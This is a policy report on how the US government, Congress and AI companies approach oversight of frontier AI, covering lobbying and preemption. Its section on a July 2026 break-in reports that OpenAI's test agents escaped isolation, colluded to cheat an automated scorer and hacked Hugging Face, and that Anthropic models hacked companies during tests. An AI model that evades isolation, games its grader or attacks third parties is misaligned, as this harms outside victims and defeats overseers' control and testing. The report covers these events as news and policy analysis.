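# Industry lobbying, White House opposition and federal oversight of frontier AI in the United States

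## Who can oversee advanced AI in Washington, and by what means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Few companies can afford to train them. The main American developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns. No federal statute sets safety duties for these developers. Instead, six companies signed a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. (The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) On 3 December the White House published dates by which the six are to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

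Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of proposals in the two chambers of Congress in September. Any that have not become law lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers and have the power to subpoena, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. President Trump, a Republican who opposes regulating AI, can still veto bills.

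### The tools, from strongest to weakest

The federal government can act on a company in several ways, and it matters who can revoke each one. Courts can strike down any action that exceeds the government's legal authority.

| Tool | Who creates it | Who can undo it | Does it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | Congress, by a later statute | Yes |
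| Agency rule | An agency with power from a statute | The agency, by a new rule, or Congress | Yes |
| Executive order | The president | The same president or any successor | Only where an existing statute allows it |
| Procurement terms | The agency that is buying | The same agency | Only if the company wants the contract |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department, under a statute | The Commerce Department | Yes, for transfers to foreign countries or foreign persons |
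| Voluntary commitment | The company, often at the White House's request | The company | No |

A statute is the slowest of these means of oversight and the most durable. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and until January 2029 a safety law will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, counts the veto as an advantage because a Congress that wants heavy regulation will have to settle for a light-touch law that the president can accept.

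Federal agencies can make rules only where Congress has given them the power. They must publish a draft, take public comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) draws a comparison with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has a full mandate. The agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Nobody in the federal government has that job for frontier models. Some agencies do have general powers that cover AI companies. The main example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

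An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him, and he needs no vote to issue or revoke one. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models, which invites developers to give the government early access, expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). When an order does impose a duty on companies, its legal force comes from an existing statute.

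Procurement and export controls give officials leverage over companies without any new law. The government is a large customer and can refuse to buy a model that it has not tested. CAISI, the Commerce Department's small AI testing center, is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. NIST says the center has an agreement to support evaluations during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Export controls are blunter. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the administration had lifted them by early July 2026. On paper, such controls have more force over a company than most executive orders. But Congress wrote the export laws to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, and they contain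 no general standard for whether a model is safe.

A voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, although the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception. It can still change what a company does. Lau and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 models to a limited preview for about two weeks, at the administration's request, while CAISI ran extra tests. OpenAI was free to refuse. They also report that a White House official then said the government had not approved the full release, because "no such permission is required or granted."

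### Preemption

States can also make binding rules, and California, New York and Illinois already have laws aimed at frontier developers. But a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can go further and bar states from regulating an entire subject. Both are called preemption.

A federal *floor* lets states set stricter rules. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and a state may require more. A federal *ceiling* blocks stricter state rules, as the Great American AI Act would. This draft, which two House members released in June 2026, would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

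Much of the fight over federal AI law is about this choice. A ceiling can remove a state's safety duty even if Congress doesn't replace it with an equally strong one. A president cannot impose either kind by executive order alone, because preemption requires a statute or an agency rule made under one.

### Who holds the tools

Trump and his advisers prefer cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. Vice President JD Vance praised this approach at the launch of the Accord, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members also include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs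 the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). No statute gives the task force power to make rules for companies, but the FTC can investigate and sue them, which may give Ferguson some influence in the group.

The Commerce Department tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but bills drafted before the change use the older name. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary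 standards, and run unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The page also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among its tasks. The center cannot require developers to hand over a model or delay its release.

The center is also tiny, with an allocation that ABC News puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The reference page *US AI Safety Institute* gives the same figure for the center's first budget in 2024, before models could do most of what now worries people. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since.

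Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in the report published by ABC News that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more money and attention. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so this account of the arrangement relies on the two former officials. According to the same report, the center had stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on how safely particular systems performed had stopped. The center still produces guidance, and by early December NIST was taking public comments on its draft about how to measure the extra help that AI gives a person attempting a task.

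The national security agencies have a separate, more secretive role, which the June order expanded. According to Pillsbury, several agencies are to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." The Treasury Department leads Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue binding directives, but they apply to federal civilian agencies, and developers can still choose not to take part.

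In Congress, the House Energy and Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over much of AI policy. Two of its members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft with the three-year ceiling. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and in June 2026 it advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without such a law, the Commerce Department can rename or reshape the center. The Senate counterpart is the Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The armed services committees write a yearly defense bill that nearly always passes, so lawmakers add provisions on other subjects to it. The House version for 2027 passed 216 to 212 with several AI measures, including a program for reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon.

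All the committee chairs change party in January. Some Democrats also want a temporary select committee on AI. Senate Democrats were debating one in late November, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In the House, Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California have pushed for one with subpoena power. But colleagues on the existing committees may not want to give up jurisdiction over AI, as LaCasse (2026) explains in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

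Frontier developers deal with officials directly and through associations, whose aims differ. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an established trade group, has fought state technology laws in court. The Little Tech Association, which more than 200 startups and investors launched in July 2026, lobbies for open AI systems and tougher competition policy against the biggest platforms. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers use, signed the Accord and has formed its own coalition to support open tools.

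The safety groups are just as mixed. METR and Apollo Research test models and depend on companies for access to them, while Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology work on policy. In September 2026, the two policy groups led more than two dozen advocates from the left and right in asking the White House to publish its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House had finished the framework in August and kept it from the public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

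### The rules that came and went, 2023 to 2025

Washington first relied on voluntary promises, and no official could penalize a company for falling short of them. In July 2023, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share what they learned about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

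On 30 October 2023, Biden went further with Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act to impose requirements on companies. This Korean War statute gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, including the power to collect information. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any existing model had used, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

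The reporting duty was legally binding but narrow. Developers had to report their test results, but the duty gave officials no power to stop a release because the results were bad. Critics thought that even this stretched a wartime law too far, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

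Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a new one directing agencies to find and undo actions taken under the old order that conflicted with his new policy. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, which Trump could end alone because Congress had passed no statute to continue it.

The 2023 promises had never depended on the order, so the companies were still free to keep or break them. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced in November 2023, also survived. Before the change of government, it was already testing unreleased models jointly with its British counterpart. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety," but the testing continued. By June 2026 the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers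 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the test. About 700 joined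 the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer graded them, more than to steal the answers. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

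People who worried about losing control of AI had heard for years that the danger was hypothetical, but this case had a named victim. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that it should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously." On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, which made it harder to treat the incident as one company's mistake. The next day, in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), a group of watchdog organizations asked Congress to investigate and blamed the lack of legally binding standards.

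On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act and a second bill that would require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The break-in was not the only reason lawmakers acted. The six sponsors of the audit bill were the same six who had backed the Great American AI Act draft in early June, and that draft already included audits. In September, when Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, people close to the talks said they were prompted by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned about human extinction.

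The break-in did shift the debate over resources and who should answer for such incidents. Obernolte said it showed the need to fund CAISI properly, and a White House official conceded that the center could "certainly benefit" from more resources but said hiring was difficult (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI of plans for a Senate subcommittee investigation and sent it 16 questions. By then, OpenAI itself was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Even so, in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

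## What AI companies and trade groups ask for, and why

Frontier developers want different things from the federal government. Anthropic wants Congress to require outside testing of the most capable models and to let the government block a dangerous release. OpenAI supports national safety requirements, but only for the most capable models. The main business associations want one national approach instead of differing state laws. Several of these positions have changed since 2023, and OpenAI's has changed more than once.

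### From licenses to lighter requests, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the government should create a regulator to license the most powerful AI models and revoke licenses where necessary. Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it builds or releases a model. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of a later interview with Altman, mentions the proposal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also endorsed licenses for advanced models in 2023. Google preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, so that health regulators would handle medical AI and bank regulators AI in lending.

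Anthropic made a smaller request, asking only for transparency. Developers would have to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and lawmakers could use that evidence to write better laws later. Amodei, the company's chief executive, later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic already thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might act dangerously on its own, but that nobody knew exactly how these risks would appear or how to test for them. A law written too early, he argued, could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. On this basis, the company supported the California and New York laws of 2025 and the Illinois law of 2026.

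In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI no longer asked for a licensing agency, and instead proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that work voluntarily with the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models, and argued that developers should not be held responsible for misuse by customers they cannot monitor. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built. Anthropic asked the government to maintain its own ability to test models for national security risks and to tighten controls on chip exports.

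The trade groups' positions were closer to those of Google and Andreessen Horowitz. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued for a single national approach, as did TechNet, an association of technology executives, and NetChoice, which represents internet companies and often sues states over their technology laws. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 for a different purpose, to develop safety practices and share them among developers.

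The July 2025 Action Plan endorsed a limited form of preemption (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A broader attempt to restrict the states had just failed in the Senate.

### Anthropic asks for binding rules

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more than transparency. Amodei argued that the risks had now arrived, citing the hacking abilities of his company's Claude Mythos Preview. He wanted a system for AI similar to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which does not let an aircraft design carry passengers until it has passed technical tests.

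Under the proposal, a qualified outside party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model's release only if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and the law would need protections against political favoritism. The testers could work for a federal agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Developers would also have to secure their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

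Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They signed as individuals, so the statement does not bind OpenAI or Meta.

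### The September 2026 essays and posts

By 9 September OpenAI was publicly calling for a slower race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

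His plan has three steps, and each divides the work differently between companies and governments:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies give outside experts ongoing access like that of an employee, so that the experts can check safety practices during training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other frontier developers.
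- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Here Amodei wanted the government's permission more than its supervision.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Anthropic's evaluators were to get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. The second step is legally difficult because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, whatever their reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent even a verified pause. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let the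 companies discuss such an agreement without requiring government officials to take part.

Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. In a longer post on the night of 13 September, he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements for frontier AI, but wrote that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to get started. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI, on its own initiative, now writes a "safety case," a documented argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.) The company's older policies had focused on the release of finished models. Altman also said he was excited by ideas such as independent auditors, and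 that OpenAI would need the government's help with international coordination.

Amodei and Altman agreed on slowing down and giving outsiders access, but differed on what the government had to do first. Altman thought each company could begin alone. Amodei had begun alone too, but he thought the larger steps required rivals to act together, which they could not safely do under existing law. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only that "Dario is right," without committing his company to anything.

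Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September. The 37-page code is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). It applies only to models that Microsoft builds in-house, not to those it buys from other developers (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The code is self-regulation because Microsoft, though it invited public comment on the draft, decides what the final version says and whether a model has broken it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, separately welcomed "deliberate pacing."

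President Trump dismissed the calls for new limits within two days, but the companies kept refining them. In an October interview, Altman said that OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed deeply. According to 虎嗅网, he supported limits and testing requirements for frontier models but opposed licenses for models a generation or two behind. He would accept limited, understandable harms resulting from this approach in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but no risk of catastrophe. He also objected to one San Francisco laboratory controlling the technology and handing out its benefits, which he presented as the direction Anthropic favored.

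On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also announced two voluntary steps. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future ones more capable.

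Within hours, Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety measures improved and human abilities grew.

### The positions side by side

Years in the table mark older positions, which a company may since have revised. "Accord" means the company accepted outside auditors under the voluntary pact of September 2026. A dash marks a point that the public statements used for that row do not settle, though the actor may have addressed it elsewhere.

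| Actor | Published frameworks | Outside audits | Mandatory pre-release review | Licensing | Liability | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants a legal duty to disclose | Wants them required by law; Accord | Yes, with power to block release | — | Keep existing law in full | Mainly a floor |
| OpenAI | Publishes its own | Favors them; Accord | Supports testing rules for frontier models | Proposed it in 2023; now opposes it for models behind the frontier | — | Sought relief from state laws (2025); "consistent" federal rules (2026) |
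| Google | Publishes its own | Accord | — | Preferred existing agencies to a new regulator (2023) | No liability for misuse it cannot monitor (2025) | For (2025) |
| Meta | Publishes its own | Accord | — | — | Opposed a California bill's liability for open models (2024) | Against differing state rules (2025) |
| Microsoft | Publishes its own; code for in-house models | — | — | For (2023) | — | — |
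| Nvidia | — | Accord | — | — | — | For a single federal rule (2025) |
| xAI | Publishes its own | Accord, through SpaceX | — | — | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Would accept a national transparency standard (2025) | — | — | Against (2023) | Punish harmful use, not model building (2025) | For (2025) |
| US Chamber of Commerce | — | — | — | — | — | For (2025) |
| TechNet | — | — | — | — | — | For (2025) |
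| NetChoice | — | — | — | — | — | For (2025) |
| Frontier Model Forum | Writes shared guidance | — | — | — | — | — |

Altman's word "consistent" leaves open whether states could add stricter rules. Amodei is more definite. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas." Those qualifiers leave some room for preemption, but much less than the trade groups have sought.

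People in the field disagree just as sharply about liability. Under tort law, people can sue a company whose carelessness harmed them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorized private bodies certify developers who choose to take part, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This would give companies a reason to accept scrutiny, but an injured person could lose the right to sue because a private body had certified the developer. Amodei rejects that kind of exchange. He wants regulation in addition to liability, and says that obeying a safety law should not by itself protect a company in court.

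### The arguments for self-regulation, and the replies

Companies know their own systems better than officials do. Even Amodei largely agrees, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. A civil servant who has never trained a frontier model could easily require the wrong test.

But a company that knows about a danger may still have strong reasons to carry on. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risks of AI acting on its own, and that he saw legislation as "the only solution." The knowledge gap can also be an argument for oversight. In July, for example, the public learned who had attacked Hugging Face only when OpenAI came forward. Amodei compares AI oversight with banking, where government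 supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. The knowledge gap is a good reason to keep Congress from writing technical tests into a statute, but a poor reason to keep inspectors out of the companies.

Rules also go out of date quickly. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, objects to bills that treat AI as static. His objection is well supported, since in four years models went from barely writing a usable line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to become outdated, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

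The reply is that waiting has the same problem, because Congress can take several years to pass a law, and lawmakers who wait for AI to settle down may act only after a disaster. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and hard to manage once they are obvious. Aviation law offers a partial solution. Congress set the general duty and left an agency to update the technical standards. That works only if the agency has the staff and authority to keep up, and CAISI has little of either.

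The complaint about conflicting state rules has probably had the most political success. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, supporters of preemption say that innovation will suffer if developers must follow a tangle of state laws. A frontier model is the same product in every state, so one strict state can in effect set terms for all the others. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Frazier compared the situation to that under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which left states largely free to obstruct one another. He argued that all Americans lose the benefits of AI if "parochial" state laws stall it.

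Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that varied state laws are useful because states can try several ideas at once and will cover issues that a single regulator would miss. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, adds that blocking state laws could entrench the industry's power, and it proposes a strong federal floor instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the federal government the lead on cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but it wants states to keep full authority until Congress has enacted and carried out a strong framework.

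That order of events matters most because the argument that rules conflict supports uniform rules, but an industry that wants no rules can also use it if Congress removes the state duties without replacing them.

Another reason is competition with China. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the world might face the same risk from Chinese models, which would catch up with American ones and eventually pass them. To anyone who thinks the leader in AI will shape the century, even a modest delay looks damaging.

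How much a safety rule would reduce the American lead over China depends on the size of that lead and on what the rule requires. Altman said in October that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, a few weeks of testing would not erase the lead. In September he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies "should justify recklessness." Anthropic argues that democracies lead mainly because they have more computing power, and it wants to protect that lead. Amodei would therefore combine a slower pace at home with tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tighter export controls would hurt Nvidia, which sells the chips and has opposed many such limits. The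 argument about competition with China is strongest against a long American pause that China has not agreed to join, but Amodei and Altman mostly want the law to require testing and auditing.

Finally, heavy rules can protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hire a compliance department, while a startup may have to give up. Smaller companies that release their models openly also worry about such rules because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

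Lawmakers can address much of this by exempting small developers. Anthropic's compute threshold would do so, and Altman's opposition to licensing older models has the same effect. An exemption helps less when a company wants to become the next frontier developer, because it would face the full cost just as it began to compete. Amodei's antitrust waiver is riskier than his testing rules, because an agreement among leading companies about how fast to progress could turn into an agreement not to compete. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to permit joint testing and shared safety information while keeping the core of competition law. That kind of collaboration would be easier to police than an agreement on pace.

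### Are the safety warnings a bid for favorable rules?

On 14 September Vice President Vance said he found it strange that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and that it felt to him like a Trojan horse, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). The suspicion goes back at least to June 2023, when Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, compared executives who call for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere reformers campaigned for it. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of promoting fears that "conveniently crush his competition."

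Some critics who take the risks seriously also point to Anthropic's commercial position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that the industry should not be allowed to police itself, which is an argument for stronger public rules. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, had noted in January that Amodei's remedies suited Anthropic's market position, but did not call him insincere.

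Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can check whom its proposals would burden. The charge of self-interest would be stronger if a company asked for licenses that burden models weaker than its own, or wanted protection from lawsuits for complying with a safety law. It would also be stronger if the company offered to accept duties it already meets in exchange for overriding stricter state rules, or sought an antitrust waiver broad enough to cover prices or market share. It would be weaker if the company backed rules that burdened it more than its rivals, or kept asking for the same rules after they stopped suiting it.

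By these measures the case against Anthropic is mixed. It wants to keep liability and most state powers, and its testing rule would apply to its own models and exempt small developers. If Amodei's account is right, the six-week delay was a substantial competitive setback, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), the prospect of a slower build-out also pushed stocks down on the Monday after his September essay. A fall in stocks is unwelcome for a company about to go public.

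However, Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would require little change from it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." The limits on chips and distillation would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Warnings about how powerful a company's products are can also serve as advertising, even when the company believes them.

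OpenAI's record fits the charge somewhat better. Altman proposed licenses in 2023, when ChatGPT had few serious rivals. By 2025, OpenAI had more competitors and was asking for relief from state laws. Self-interest could explain that change, but so could the arrival of an administration with no interest in creating a new regulator. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

Some of the warnings come from people with less to gain. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both companies, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The signers of the July statement work for rival firms, so a rule that favored one firm would hurt many of them, although they could all profit from a rule that kept newcomers out. Comparing the essays with what the same companies' lobbyists tell Congress about particular bills would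 be a better test than reading the essays alone.

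## Lobbying, campaign money and access to officials

Disclosure law makes that comparison difficult. Companies must report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not whether they support or oppose those bills. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, must name their donors, but the nonprofits that work alongside them usually do not have to. A private conversation with the president may leave no public record.

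### Registered lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts officials more than once for a paying client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who meets a senator twice a year therefore usually doesn't have to register. A lobbyist's employer must report every quarter how much it spent, who lobbied, on what subjects, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. The report does not include the officials' names, the meeting dates or the documents exchanged.

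| Company | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (Q3 2026) | $5.8 million (Q3 2025) | +2% |
| Google | $3.57 million (Q2 2026) | $3.2 million (Q2 2025) | +12% |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million (Q2 2026) | $920,000 (Q2 2025) | +114% |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million (Q2 2026) | $620,000 (Q2 2025) | +102% |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million (Q2 2026) | $920,000 (Q3 2025) | +30% in three quarters |
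| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.3 million (Q3 2025) | $1 million or less in any earlier quarter | at least +30% |

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta again spent more on lobbying than any other big technology company. But Meta's total covers every issue it lobbies on, including child safety and privacy, so it doesn't show how much the company spent on AI lobbying. Google's total is similarly broad, and has grown slowly from the level Axios (2025) reported a year earlier.

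The newer lobbying operations are growing much faster. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, reports in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago. Anthropic and Nvidia have roughly doubled their spending since the second quarter of 2025, based on that quarter's figures in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). OpenAI's spending has risen less, from the $920,000 reported in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), but it spent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter.

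Estimates of lobbying spending differ by source, so combining them is risky. Issue One puts second-quarter spending by Google's parent, Alphabet, at $5.3 million, far above the Google figure in the table, probably because it includes more filings. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's method implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The 61% increase is therefore more useful than the $7.5 million total.

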